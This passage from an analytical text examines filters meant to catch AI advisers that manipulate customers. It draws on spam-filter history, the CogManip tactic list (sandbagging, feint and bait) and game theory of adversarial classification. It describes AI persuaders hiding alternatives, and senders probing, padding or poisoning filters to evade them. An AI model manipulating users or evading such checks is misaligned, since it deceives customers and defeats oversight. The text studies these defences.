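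The detectors may have succeeded partly because people can agree on what the detectors were looking for. Two annotators who labelled 300 replies reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether a reply was exploitative. The alpha reported earlier for manipulative cues, which uses the same scale, was close to zero between experts and laypeople on a sample of difficult messages. It is easier to judge whether a reply uses the customer's money worries as a reason to buy than whether it is manipulative.

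The narrow question leaves out a lot of manipulation. The savings adviser's message with the selected facts uses nothing the customer disclosed, so even a perfect detector of such use would not flag it.

### What a written rule would have to capture

Supporters of readable rules might try to cover more ground by writing one rule for each tactic. *CogManip* comes with definitions that could serve as a first draft. Its 15 strategies each have a description and a test for deciding whether an AI has used them. Some of these tests would be hard for any outside filter to apply:

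| Strategy | What the definition requires | What a filter would need |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | Pressure to act at once or face disaster | The message, and a way to check the deadline |
| Emotional blackmail | A suggestion that refusing will harm family or other people | The message, and some idea of whether the harm is real |
| Obfuscation | Playing down a risk, or avoiding a clear answer for at least two turns | Several turns of conversation |
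| Feint and bait | Giving way on a minor point to win trust, then returning to the main aim | Several turns, and the AI's plan |
| Strategic sandbagging | Posing as neutral or uncertain while steering the user, for example by hiding alternatives | The AI's plan, and the missing alternatives |

Eight of the 15 tests refer to the AI's private reasoning, which the judge in these experiments could read but a customer's filter can't. Without that reasoning, a rule for feint and bait would have to flag anyone who concedes a point and then continues to disagree, as people do in most reasonable arguments.

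The strategies the judge found most often are among those whose tests require access to private reasoning. In 13,000 conversations between 13 models and a simulated user, the three most common were excessive flattery or empathy, secretly working against the user's aims, and strategic sandbagging. The judge never found an AI flatly denying facts the user had described, which would be much easier to spot. Sandbagging is the strategy in the list closest to the savings adviser's selection of facts.

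These frequencies may be too high. The judge was instructed to give at least a low score to even the faintest sign of a planned strategy, and its scores correlated with human ones at only 0.459. The most common strategies, sandbagging and secretly working against the user, may also be fairly weak, since they were not associated with lower resistance from the simulated user. Resistance fell most steeply with invented facts, false claims of authority, and feint and bait, all of which were rarer. If real people respond similarly, a filter could miss the most common tactics and still stop some of the worst. Invented facts and false claims of authority can at least be checked.

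Manipulative tactics are much easier to identify with access to the AI's plan. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that tells users which manipulative tactics an AI is using. It works because the AI reports its own tactics, which no dishonest company would arrange. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics with an independent classifier instead, its kappa was below 0.11, barely better than chance.

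### Judging with and without the documents

A filter without access to an adviser's plan may still have access to the facts the adviser is working from. In a small test, Levy and colleagues gave AI advisers a question with a correct answer and a set of documents that supported it. One adviser argued honestly for the correct answer, while three others argued for a wrong one, with increasing aggression. A language model then rated how manipulative each adviser was, without being told which was which.

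When the judge could read the documents, it rated the honest adviser as the least manipulative of the four, even without being told the correct answer. Without the documents, it rated the honest adviser as the most manipulative. The test used one question, 20 responses from each adviser, and the same model as both adviser and judge, so the exact ranking may not hold up elsewhere. But the result fits the airline case, where detectors improved when they could read the customer's message. It also suggests that a filter that judges wording alone could steer customers away from the honest adviser, which would be worse than missing manipulation.

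Documents can help readable rules as much as classifiers. The adviser can enter false information in a form, but if the bank published its terms in a standard format, a rule could search each message for account names and attach the official terms for any it found. It would do this whether the message was honest or misleading, so it wouldn't need to recognise manipulation.

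## How rules and classifiers fared against spammers and advertisers

For more than 20 years, spammers have changed their messages to get past email filters. Engineers have tried hand-written rules, learned classifiers and checks on the sender, and have published a good deal about how each failed.

### SpamAssassin's rules and scores

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter that runs hundreds of tests on each email. People write the tests, often as patterns of characters. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a pattern that matches four misspellings of "Viagra", including "Vigara" and "Viaggra". Each test is worth a number of points. The filter adds up the points for every test an email matches and, by default, treats the email as spam if the total passes 5.

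One set of scores in SpamAssassin's score file gives an email 2.683 points for the greeting "Dear Friend", 1.404 for "act now" in capitals and 2.910 for a money-back guarantee. An email with only the first two phrases gets 4.087 points and reaches the inbox. Adding the guarantee raises the total to 6.997, and the email goes to the spam folder.

Any one of the savings customer's three rules can flag a message alone, whereas a points system lets an honest sender write "ACT NOW" once without having the email filtered out. But with points, a single rule no longer fully explains a verdict, and that kind of explanation was one of the main attractions of a readable list.

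Nobody chose the figure of 2.683 for "Dear Friend". In early versions, a genetic algorithm set the scores by trying many combinations and breeding from the best ones. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, replaced it with a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, which cut the computing time from several hours to about 15 seconds. For each training email, the perceptron calculates

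*f* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the email matches test *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *wᵢ* is the weight of that test, and *b* is a constant. A positive *f* means spam. The program compares its answer with the correct label, nudges the weights of the matched tests to reduce the error, and moves on to the next email. At the end it multiplies every weight by −5/*b*. Since *b* is negative, this turns the weights into scores with a threshold of 5.

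SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes a collection of about a million emails that some 15 volunteers had labeled by hand. The developers aimed for roughly one false alarm in every 2,500 legitimate emails.

Fitted scores can look strange. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that an email with a very high estimated probability of being spam can get fewer points for that probability than an email with a lower one, because the first email will probably match many other tests as well. Anyone can look up the scores and predict a verdict, but it is hard to tell whether any one score is right. SpamAssassin was never purely a hand-specified filter, because people chose what to look for but used training data to set how much each thing counted.

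### Graham's word statistics

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham also began with rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he reports that a rule looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly caught 1.2% of his other mail. He spent about six months adding more rules, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to recognise, and stricter filters produced more false alarms.

He then had software count words in about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 legitimate ones. It included the headers, which record details such as the sender and the email's route. If a word occurs *s* times in *S* spam emails and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, its spam probability is

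*p* = (*s*/*S*) / (*s*/*S* + 2*g*/*G*).

Graham's spam filter counted each appearance of a word in legitimate email twice, because he thought losing a real email was far worse than receiving a spam. He kept each word's spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and gave unfamiliar words a probability of 0.4.

For a new email, the filter takes the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them. For three words with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the formula, which Graham writes out in *Probability*, is

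*P* = *abc* / (*abc* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)).

The formula in Paul Graham's spam filter assumes that words are independent pieces of evidence and that spam and legitimate email are equally common. Graham treated any email with a spam probability above 0.9 as spam.

His own mail gave "investment" a probability of 0.86, "valuable" 0.82 and "sorry" 0.08. An email containing only "valuable investment" would score (0.86 × 0.82) / (0.86 × 0.82 + 0.14 × 0.18), or about 0.97, and the filter would block it. With "sorry" added, the calculation becomes

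*P* = (0.86 × 0.82 × 0.08) / (0.86 × 0.82 × 0.08 + 0.14 × 0.18 × 0.92) ≈ 0.71,

and the email gets through. A single innocent word matters less in a longer email, but spammers would soon add more than one.

Graham's filter learned its criteria from examples, but people could still read the criteria, which were a table of words and probabilities. He could explain any verdict by listing 15 entries. The table included signs of spam he hadn't thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good an indicator as any pornographic term. By the following year the table had grown from about 23,000 entries to 187,000, partly because the software now treated "free" in a subject line separately from "free" in the body. Anyone could still look up an entry, but the table was too long for anyone to be likely to read in full.

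In 2002 Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false alarms. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he reported that four of about 1,750 spams got through in one month, a detection rate of about 99.75%. By then he had counted five false alarms in about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%, though he didn't trust that number because the sample was small. All these figures come from Graham's own mail, filtered with statistics from that same mail. An earlier filter by two other researchers had caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false alarms. Graham thought the most important reason for its worse results was probably that it ignored the headers, which means that even his "content" filter relied heavily on information about the sender.

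He argued that spammers could get round any other barrier, but not software that recognised their message, because "they have to deliver their message, whatever it is". He predicted that they would resort to emails like "Thought you should check out the following", with a link, which might pass the filter but would get few clicks. Spam already drew at most 15 responses per million emails, compared with 3,000 per million for mailed catalogues, so a further drop could put many spammers out of business. In this reference's terms, he was counting on a high evasion cost.

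One of the four spams he missed in 2003 fitted the prediction well. The sender claimed to have finished a homepage and asked him to look at it, but the page advertised pornography. Two other kinds gave him more trouble. Invitations to view a woman's dating profile made a sales pitch without sales language. Offers of contract programming from companies in places such as Bulgaria used the same words as his real mail, because he was a programmer. The savings adviser poses the same problem as those companies, since an honest adviser would also write about rates, fees and guarantees.

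### How spammers responded to public rules

SpamAssassin's rules are public, so spammers can read them. Graham mentioned a company that would run a client's mailing through SpamAssassin and report whether it would pass. The evidence is mixed on whether a rule stops working almost as soon as the developers publish it.

jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows one very successful test. It recognised a technical marker that some mailing software put between the parts of an email, and it matched 17.5% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. The rule became public in May 2004 and reached ordinary users that September. It declined slowly after that, and in May 2005 it still caught a good portion of spam. The post suggests that many spammers used pirated mailing software they couldn't update, and that they cared more about getting past the filters of large providers such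 as AOL.

Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. For every release except the newest, spam from after the release date matched fewer of that release's new rules, on average, than spam from before it. The January 2007 release was the best of the six on more than 65% of spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of spam from 2007. Some tactics nearly disappeared once a rule covered them. Subject lines in all capitals, for example, fell from 13% of spam to 1%. Other tactics spread despite the rules, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% to 5%.

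SpamAssassin's history shows how much upkeep a rule list needs. The first release had 655 rules and the last had 475. Between those releases, the developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268. These figures don't prove that spammers were reacting to SpamAssassin, because spam would have changed anyway and developers write rules for the spam they have already seen.

Spammers also disguised words by misspelling them. A learned filter should handle "vi@gra" better than a rule list does, because hardly anyone writes it in legitimate mail, so the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. A rule writer has to guess each variant. SpamAssassin's score file still contains rules named after "c0mpany", "l0an" and "p1ll", but all are disabled with a score of 0.

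9to5Google describes how spammers still disguise text with lookalike letters, invisible characters and stuffed keywords to get past Gmail's classifiers. Google responded with RETVec, a method of turning text into numbers that tolerates such changes. According to TechRadar's *Google unveils new next generation security system to keep your Gmail account*, RETVec raised Google's spam detection rate by 38%.

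### Padding a message with innocent words

As the three-word example shows, padding could work because words typical of legitimate email offset words typical of spam. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many such words a spammer would need to add. They trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, a close relative of Graham's. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up a weight for each word but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both to wrongly block 10% of legitimate email, a high rate that partly reflected mistakes in the users' labels.

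Random dictionary words backfired. Spammers had already used them so much that they made an email look more like spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) also notes that adding random or common words failed against a naive Bayes filter. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam did much better, and a spammer who could send test emails to the filter did better still. This is how many words it took to get half the blocked spam through:

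| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English and rare in spam, with no testing | 112 words | 149 words |
| The first effective words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 test emails | 20 words, 4,262 test emails |
| The most effective words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 test emails | 9 words, 68,987 test emails |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam emails than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but spammers could beat it much more easily by sending test emails. It relied heavily on a few words, which a spammer could find. Someone who chose a persuasion filter by its accuracy on ordinary messages might therefore choose the one that is easier to beat.

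Attacks that used test emails cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on emails padded in the same way, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. This was an easy test, since the new attack drew on the same list of words. They said they hoped a filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

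Channel limits would help here too. The savings customer's limit of 50 words per reply would prevent an adviser from adding 112 innocent words, but not nine. Padding would also hurt a persuader more than it hurts a spammer, because people skip a block of irrelevant text at the bottom of an email, while an adviser that kept adding irrelevant words to a chat would soon sound odd.

### Corrupting what the filter learns

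Frequent retraining also gives spammers a way to corrupt what a filter learns. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter based partly on Graham's ideas, by sending it spam emails that each contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. When the recipient correctly marked these emails as spam, the filter learned to treat all those words as slightly suspicious. When such emails made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter sent 36% of legitimate email to the spam folder or marked it "unsure". Most people would switch off a filter like that and receive all the spam again.

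When these emails made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine emails together, so a simple limit on length might have stopped them.

A second attack was narrower and harder to stop. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a client to miss a rival's bid, and so sends the client spam that mentions the rival's company name, products and staff. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email could change how the filter classified 60% of targets.

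The company behind the savings adviser could try the same thing by sending the customer obviously manipulative messages about the steady account from other addresses. If the customer reported them, a filter that learned from those reports might start to flag honest advisers who recommend that account.

One defence trained the filter with and without each new email and rejected any email that made the filter noticeably worse. In a small test, it caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. This defence failed against the narrow attack, whose damage appears only when the rival's email arrives. Another defence adjusted the thresholds automatically, which protected legitimate email but left almost all spam marked "unsure".

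### Checking the sender

While these contests over wording continued, email providers began to check who was sending. A domain is the part of an email address after the @ sign. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its email, and DKIM adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC lets the owner specify what should happen to email when neither check confirms the domain in the "From" line. These exact rules apply regardless of the message's wording, so they belong with channel limits.

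Authentication proves only that an email comes from the domain it names, so it is much more useful when combined with a record of how that domain has behaved. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google counted spam and legitimate email from each source and turned the counts into a reputation score. Email from sources with very low scores went straight to spam. The system also used hand-written rules, rules that software had learned, and groups of similar messages, and these methods overlapped a lot. Spammers responded by opening thousands of accounts at reputable free email services, whose messages passed authentication.

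Taylor and colleagues wanted to be able to explain concisely why any message had gone to spam, but they also wanted to keep spammers from working out how the filter behaved. They therefore decided against sorting a user's spam folder by score. Sorting would have helped people find false alarms, but spammers could have used the order to test their messages. An auditable persuasion filter has the same problem, because if a customer can read that "closes at" triggers a flag, the adviser can too.

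Public rules about senders are harder to evade than public rules about wording. Google publishes exact requirements in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* and tells senders rejected by Gmail which one they failed. A spammer who studies the requirement for a valid signature can pass it only by adding a valid signature, which is what Google wanted. But an adviser who studies the rule about "closes at" can evade it by writing "ends at".

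The requirements are strictest for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more emails a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google counts all emails from one main domain together, including those from its subdomains. These senders must use all three authentication standards and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. They should keep the share of emails that recipients report as spam below 0.1%, and at 0.3% they lose access to Google's help with delivery problems. In November 2025, Google began enforcing the requirements more strictly by temporarily or permanently rejecting emails that don't meet them. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* has set similar authentication requirements for large senders to Outlook.com since May 2025.

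It is hard to tell how much of email's success came from these checks. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports that unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Neither figure measures spam directly, because a spammer who starts signing messages drops out of the count without sending any less.

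Gmail's overall figures don't separate the effect of rules from that of classifiers either. Kumaran (2019), in *Spam does not bring us joy*, credited learned models and other protections with blocking more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google gave the same figure in 2023, after the new requirement. Classifiers have clearly remained important. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reported that a new language model trained on spam, phishing and malware was blocking 20% more spam than before. Large providers seem to have succeeded by combining exact checks on the sender with learned judgements about the message.

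### Ad blockers

Advertisers have faced a more purely rule-based defence. EasyList is a public, volunteer-maintained list of rules that tells ad blockers which web addresses to block and which parts of a page to hide. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2020) applied it to 10,000 websites and found that about 90% of its blocking rules brought no benefit in ordinary browsing. EasyList's maintainers added rules quickly but, unlike SpamAssassin's developers, rarely removed any.

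A list can protect people well even if most of its rules are useless, but it is harder to audit because someone checking it has to read ten rules to find one that matters. Advertisers can also avoid a rule that blocks an address by moving the ad to a different one, such as that of the website showing the ad.

Visual ad blockers, which use a learned classifier to examine the finished page as a person would see it, were meant to end the contest between advertisers and ad blockers, but they can be fooled too. The hope was that advertisers would struggle to make an ad that people could see and software couldn't detect. In *AdVersarial* (2019), Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven of the detectors they attacked by making small changes to ads, to the logos that identify ads and to ordinary page content. In one demonstration, a person could upload an altered picture to Facebook that caused another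 user's ad blocker to remove a third person's harmless post.

An ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so an advertiser can download a copy and test images against it in private. The same would be true of any persuasion filter that customers can install.

Image classifiers are especially easy to evade because an advertiser can change thousands of pixels slightly without changing what people see, so the ad keeps all its appeal. Text offers less room for invisible changes. The closest equivalent is swapping in lookalike letters, which software can convert to ordinary ones before the filter runs. Changing a word usually changes something for the reader too, although the adviser loses nothing by replacing "closes at" with "ends at".

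### How far the comparison with spam goes

Graham expected filters to win by making spam unprofitable, but that argument depends on spammers sending in bulk. At 15 responses per million emails, a modest fall in the response rate could ruin a spammer. A conversational persuader can stay profitable after a much larger fall. Suppose the bank earns £50 from each bonus account and each conversation costs it 5p in computing. The adviser then breaks even if it persuades one customer in 1,000. In the experiments on AI sellers, about 40% of people chose sponsored products. At a similar rate, a filter could cut the adviser's success by nine-tenths, to about 4%, and the bank would still make a large profit.

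Bulk sending also helps a filter recognise spam, because many people receive similar emails and some of them complain. An AI adviser, however, can write a different message for every customer. The company behind it can still test messages against a filter more than once, and if a million customers install the same filter, it can spread the cost of testing over all of them. Graham's remedy was to train each person's filter on their own mail, so that a message tuned to one filter might fail on another. But a customer who talks to a savings adviser once every few years would have almost nothing to train a filter on.

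Checks on the sender would do little about the savings adviser, because its messages come from the bank's registered account and would pass every authentication test. The checks would help against a stranger posing as the bank, or against one persuader using several false identities to agree with itself.

Reputation looks more promising, but it depends on people knowing when someone has wronged them. Graham observed that recipients recognise spam easily, and both his filter and Gmail's limits on complaints rely on them to report it. A customer who reads the selected facts thinks the message is helpful, and doesn't complain until the rate falls to 1% six months later. A reputation system could use these late complaints to protect future customers if the bank still used the same adviser.

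Graham's claim that spammers must deliver their message needs the most adjustment for AI persuasion. A spam filter only has to recognise a sales pitch, because the recipient never asked for one. The savings customer did ask for advice about accounts, so a filter there has to tell fair selling from unfair selling, which is much harder. The adviser also does its damage by leaving something out, which gives the filter no message to recognise.

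Spam usually works only if the recipient clicks a link, opens a file or makes a payment, which gives a filter something else to check. Graham suggested having software visit the link and inspect the page. The savings adviser also depends on an action, since the customer must eventually open an account, and a filter could show the official terms at that moment however subtle the conversation had been. A persuader who only wants to change someone's opinion of a political party never has to ask for anything a filter could check.

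## Whether a capable persuader can always find a message that passes

Stopping most spam is enough for a spam filter, but a persuasion filter could stop most manipulative messages and still protect nobody, because the savings adviser needs only one message that passes the filter and persuades.

To put this more exactly, let *M* be the set of messages the adviser could send and *P* the set that the filter permits. Let *e*(*m*) be the effect of a message *m*, measured here as the number of extra customers in every 100 who open the bonus account after reading it. An adviser that knows the filter and wants sales will send the strongest permitted message, which has an effect of

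max *e*(*m*) over all *m* in *P*.

The filter can block any number of weaker messages without changing this figure. The filter's evasion cost is the maximum over all of *M* minus this figure.

### Banning three tactics out of five

Suppose the adviser has five tactics and the filter recognises three of them perfectly. These numbers are invented:

| Tactic | Extra bonus accounts per 100 customers | Filter's verdict |
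|---|---|---|
| False deadline | 42 | Block |
| Invented expert endorsement | 40 | Block |
| Selected facts | 39 | Permit |
| Underselling the steady account | 36 | Permit |
| Guilt appeal | 25 | Block |

Someone tests the filter on old conversations in which the adviser used each tactic equally often. The filter blocks 60% of the messages. If a blocked message has no effect, the average effect falls from 36.4 extra accounts per 100 customers to 15, so the filter seems to remove more than half of the harm. But once the adviser learns what passes and sends the selected facts every time, the average rises to 39. That is only 3 below the maximum possible without the filter. Customers are slightly worse off than when the average was 36.4, because the adviser no longer sends guilt appeals, which are less effective.

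The same three rules would work well with different numbers. If the selected facts won only 12 extra accounts and underselling won 10, the rules would cut the maximum from 42 to 12. So the example shows that the share of messages blocked is a poor measure of protection, but it doesn't show that filters fail. Protection depends on whether the permitted tactics include a good substitute for the banned ones. Supplying facts was a good substitute in the political experiments, while the discreet model in the finance studies was a weaker one, at least for strengthening existing preferences.

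Adding a rule can only shrink *P*, so a longer blocklist never does worse by this measure, unless customers trust a message more because a filter let it through.

### A game between filter and sender

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began the mathematical study of senders who adapt. In its game, a spammer gains something when an email gets through and loses something with each change to it. The spammer looks for the changes that would get the email past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't edit an email so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product.

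They tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spams. Getting a spam through was worth 20 units to the spammer, and each added or replaced word cost one unit. In another version, the spammer paid by the character and could afford 200. The ordinary filter was a naive Bayes filter that took no account of disguises, while the other filter expected them:

| Spams missed, out of 481 | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects disguises |
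|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | Not tested |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The filter that expects disguises looks at an email *x′* and works out which spams a spammer would have turned into it. It then adds up the probabilities of those originals:

P(*x′* | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over every *x* that the spammer would change into *x′*.

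An innocent-looking email therefore becomes suspicious if it is also the easiest disguise for many common spams. This worked almost perfectly against padding and blocked no legitimate email. It worked less well when spammers swapped words for synonyms, missing about a third of the spam, and that tactic is closer to what a persuader would do.

Even these results assume that the filter's owner and the spammer know each other's costs and aims. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, call this unrealistic in security. In their alternative, the filter's owner starts with a range of guesses about what the spammer wants and what each change to a message costs. Software draws many possible spammers from that range, finds the best attack for each, and uses the results to estimate how likely a spammer is to disguise a message in a given way.

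Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. In the version with added words, the filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the game continued. The spammer added words that the filter associated with legitimate email, and the filter learned to discount them. When the spammer stopped using those words, the filter came to associate them with legitimate email again, so the spammer went back to them.

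A filter designed to anticipate disguises can learn to flag padding because honest people seldom pad their emails. It would find little to flag in the savings adviser's message, because an honest adviser could easily write the same selected facts word for word.

### Learning a filter by testing it

In that game, the spammer could see the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how well a sender can do without seeing inside the filter, by submitting test messages and noting which ones pass. The sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. If *a*(*x*) is the cost of sending *x* instead of the ideal sales pitch, the sender wants to find

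min *a*(*x*) over all *x* that pass.

Finding the message that passes while losing the least persuasive effect is the same problem as finding the strongest message that passes.

Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are numbers, the sender can get as close as it likes to the passing message that departs least from its original, and the number of tests it needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If the features are words that are either present or absent, and every change counts equally, the sender can always find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The sender can do this without understanding how the filter works. Finding out whether a particular word matters to such a filter at all can be extremely hard, because the problem is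 NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

In trials on two Hotmail filters, a sender that could change 1,000 common English words typically needed 34 changes and 25,000 tests to beat a naive Bayes filter, and 12 changes and 10,000 tests to beat a maximum entropy filter. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and none used over 50% more. But in 16% of the naive Bayes trials and 28% of the maximum entropy trials, the sender couldn't begin the attack because it never found a word that changed the verdict.

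Secret rule lists can be even easier to uncover. If each rule flags messages that contain a certain combination of phrases, the sender can test every combination. With 1,000 candidate phrases and at most two phrases per rule, that takes 500,500 tests. A sender with its own copy of the filter, running 1,000 tests a second, would finish in under nine minutes.

Some filters resist this kind of testing. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that passes exactly two messages. A sender who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying an enormous number of possibilities, about 1.1 quadrillion if a message has 50 features that are each present or absent.

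### Publishing the rules or hiding them

Keeping a filter secret doesn't change which permitted message is most persuasive; it only makes the adviser search longer for it. Lowd and Meek's results suggest how much longer. A secret that takes 10,000 test emails to uncover gives some protection against a lone fraudster, but not much against a company that can install the same filter as its customers.

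Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues also call secrecy "not a robust solution" in *Strategic Classification* (2015), because information leaks, outsiders can learn a lot from a classifier's decisions, and the law requires openness in some public uses. In their opening example, a school finds that children from homes with more books do better. If the school announces that it will count books when it chooses pupils, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

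"Strategic Classification" assumes that the rule is public and studies which rule works best under that condition. One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier *f* that accepts (1) or rejects (−1). The other player, the Contestant, starts with features *x* and can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 2 more to the Contestant than rejection, so a Contestant who would be rejected changes its features if it can reach an accepted *y* at a cost below 2. The Jury wants to give the Contestant the verdict that its original features deserved.

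Sometimes the answer is to set a higher bar. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with scores from 1 to 100, where people who score at least 50 deserve to pass and raising a score by one point takes effort worth a third of the value of passing. If the Jury announces a bar of 50, people with 48 or 49 will raise their scores to reach it. If it announces 52, someone with 49 gains nothing by adding three points, but people with 50 or 51 still benefit from raising their scores. Every verdict is then correct, but those with 50 or 51 have to work for a pass they should have got without effort. A strict public persuasion filter would likewise make honest advisers rewrite good messages to get them through.

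Hardt and colleagues found a fast method for choosing a near-optimal public rule when costs are separable, meaning that they take the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

In the book example, a family going from 50 books to 100 pays the price of the extra 50, however it got the first 50. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separability a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement. Separability seems especially doubtful for language, where the effort a change takes depends on the rest of the message. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes finding it as computationally intractable.

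A rule can be useful without being the best possible one, so that result is less discouraging than it sounds. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method of Hardt and colleagues beat a standard classifier even when spammers changed their reviews only a little and the researchers had badly estimated how hard each feature was to change. The method relies on features that are hard for spammers to change. For example, a spammer who writes a review to spread a link to malicious software can't remove the link without defeating the review's purpose. The adviser can evade the savings customer's rule about "closes at" without losing anything, but it would lose many of its sales under a rule that made it state how long the 5% lasts.

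More recently, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) also treated the filter as visible in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*. They assume that the filter is set first and that the sender, when several replies are equally good for it, picks the one that is worst for the filter's accuracy. On spam and fake reviews, their model predicted later data more accurately than an earlier model of the same kind. They also discuss an objection to models in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A fraudster wants money and doesn't care about the filter's error rate as such. The bank doesn't need to mislead anyone either, if it can make the same profit from an account worth having.

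A filter's owner could show the rules to auditors and hide them from senders. But the customer would then have to trust the auditors, and senders could still uncover the rules by testing the filter.

### Random thresholds

A defender could also publish the rules but leave part of each verdict to chance. If a filter always flags messages above a certain strength, the adviser can write one just below that strength. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, proved that in their version of the game the defender must randomise. The defender should set a random threshold on how much an attack is worth to the attacker, so that more profitable attacks are more likely to be detected.

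In this game, an attack *v* brings the attacker a reward *R*(*v*) even if the defender detects it, while detection costs the attacker *d* in lost future opportunities. If *π*(*v*) is the chance of detection, the attacker expects

*R*(*v*) − *d* × *π*(*v*).

Suppose each of the bank's messages is worth £10, £20, £30 or £40 to the bank, and a flag costs it £40 in future business. The filter picks one of four policies with equal probability: flag everything worth £20 or more, everything worth £30 or more, everything worth £40, or nothing.

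| Value of the message to the bank | Chance of a flag | Expected gain for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 0% | £10 |
| £20 | 25% | £20 − £10 = £10 |
| £30 | 50% | £30 − £20 = £10 |
| £40 | 75% | £40 − £30 = £10 |

The bank gains nothing by sending a stronger message. A fixed rule that flagged every message worth £20 or more would also limit the bank to £10, but would cause more false alarms. If honest messages were spread evenly over the four levels, the fixed rule would flag 75% of them and the random rule 37.5%.

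The attacker's best reply in this game is to copy normal behaviour, choosing only the normal actions that benefit it most. The selected-facts message fits this description fairly well. In practice, the filter also needs an estimate of each message's value to the sender. A bank can estimate that value for a fraudulent card payment, but nobody can read the persuasive value of a sentence from its text.

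Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, extended the result to a defender who doesn't know which of several kinds of attacker it faces. A randomly drawn threshold is still optimal, though its form is more complicated. The defender's strategy also has the best worst-case result, so in this model the defender can publish the probabilities and needs to hide only which threshold it drew.

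Published odds are less auditable than published rules, because people can read the criteria and calculate how likely a message is to be flagged but can't predict the verdict. A filter that uses such odds also isn't rule-based in this reference's sense, since the same message can get different verdicts. Two honest advisers could send identical sentences and only one might receive a warning, which would be hard to justify to the adviser who was warned. Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid this in some settings by requiring identical outcomes for applicants with identical features.

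Auditors would also find it harder to confirm that the owner is using the published odds, because a single verdict is almost no evidence. If a message should trigger a flag 25% of the time, an auditor who submits 1,000 copies should see between about 223 and 277 flags in 95% of such tests. That would expose a filter that flagged the message 35% of the time, but not one that made an exception for a particular bank. The owner could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its random numbers in advance and release the numbers later, so that auditors could rerun every verdict.

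In Braverman and Garg's model, random verdicts make it pointless for people to alter their features. Once everyone has stopped, the owner can improve its accuracy by quietly going back to a fixed threshold, so the arrangement is stable only if something makes the owner keep randomising at the same odds. Auditors would therefore have good reason to check that it does. Braverman and Garg suggest that it may be easier to hold an owner to seeing less information than to ignoring what it has seen. In the game that Dritsoula and colleagues studied, the attacker randomises too, so neither side gains by changing strategy.

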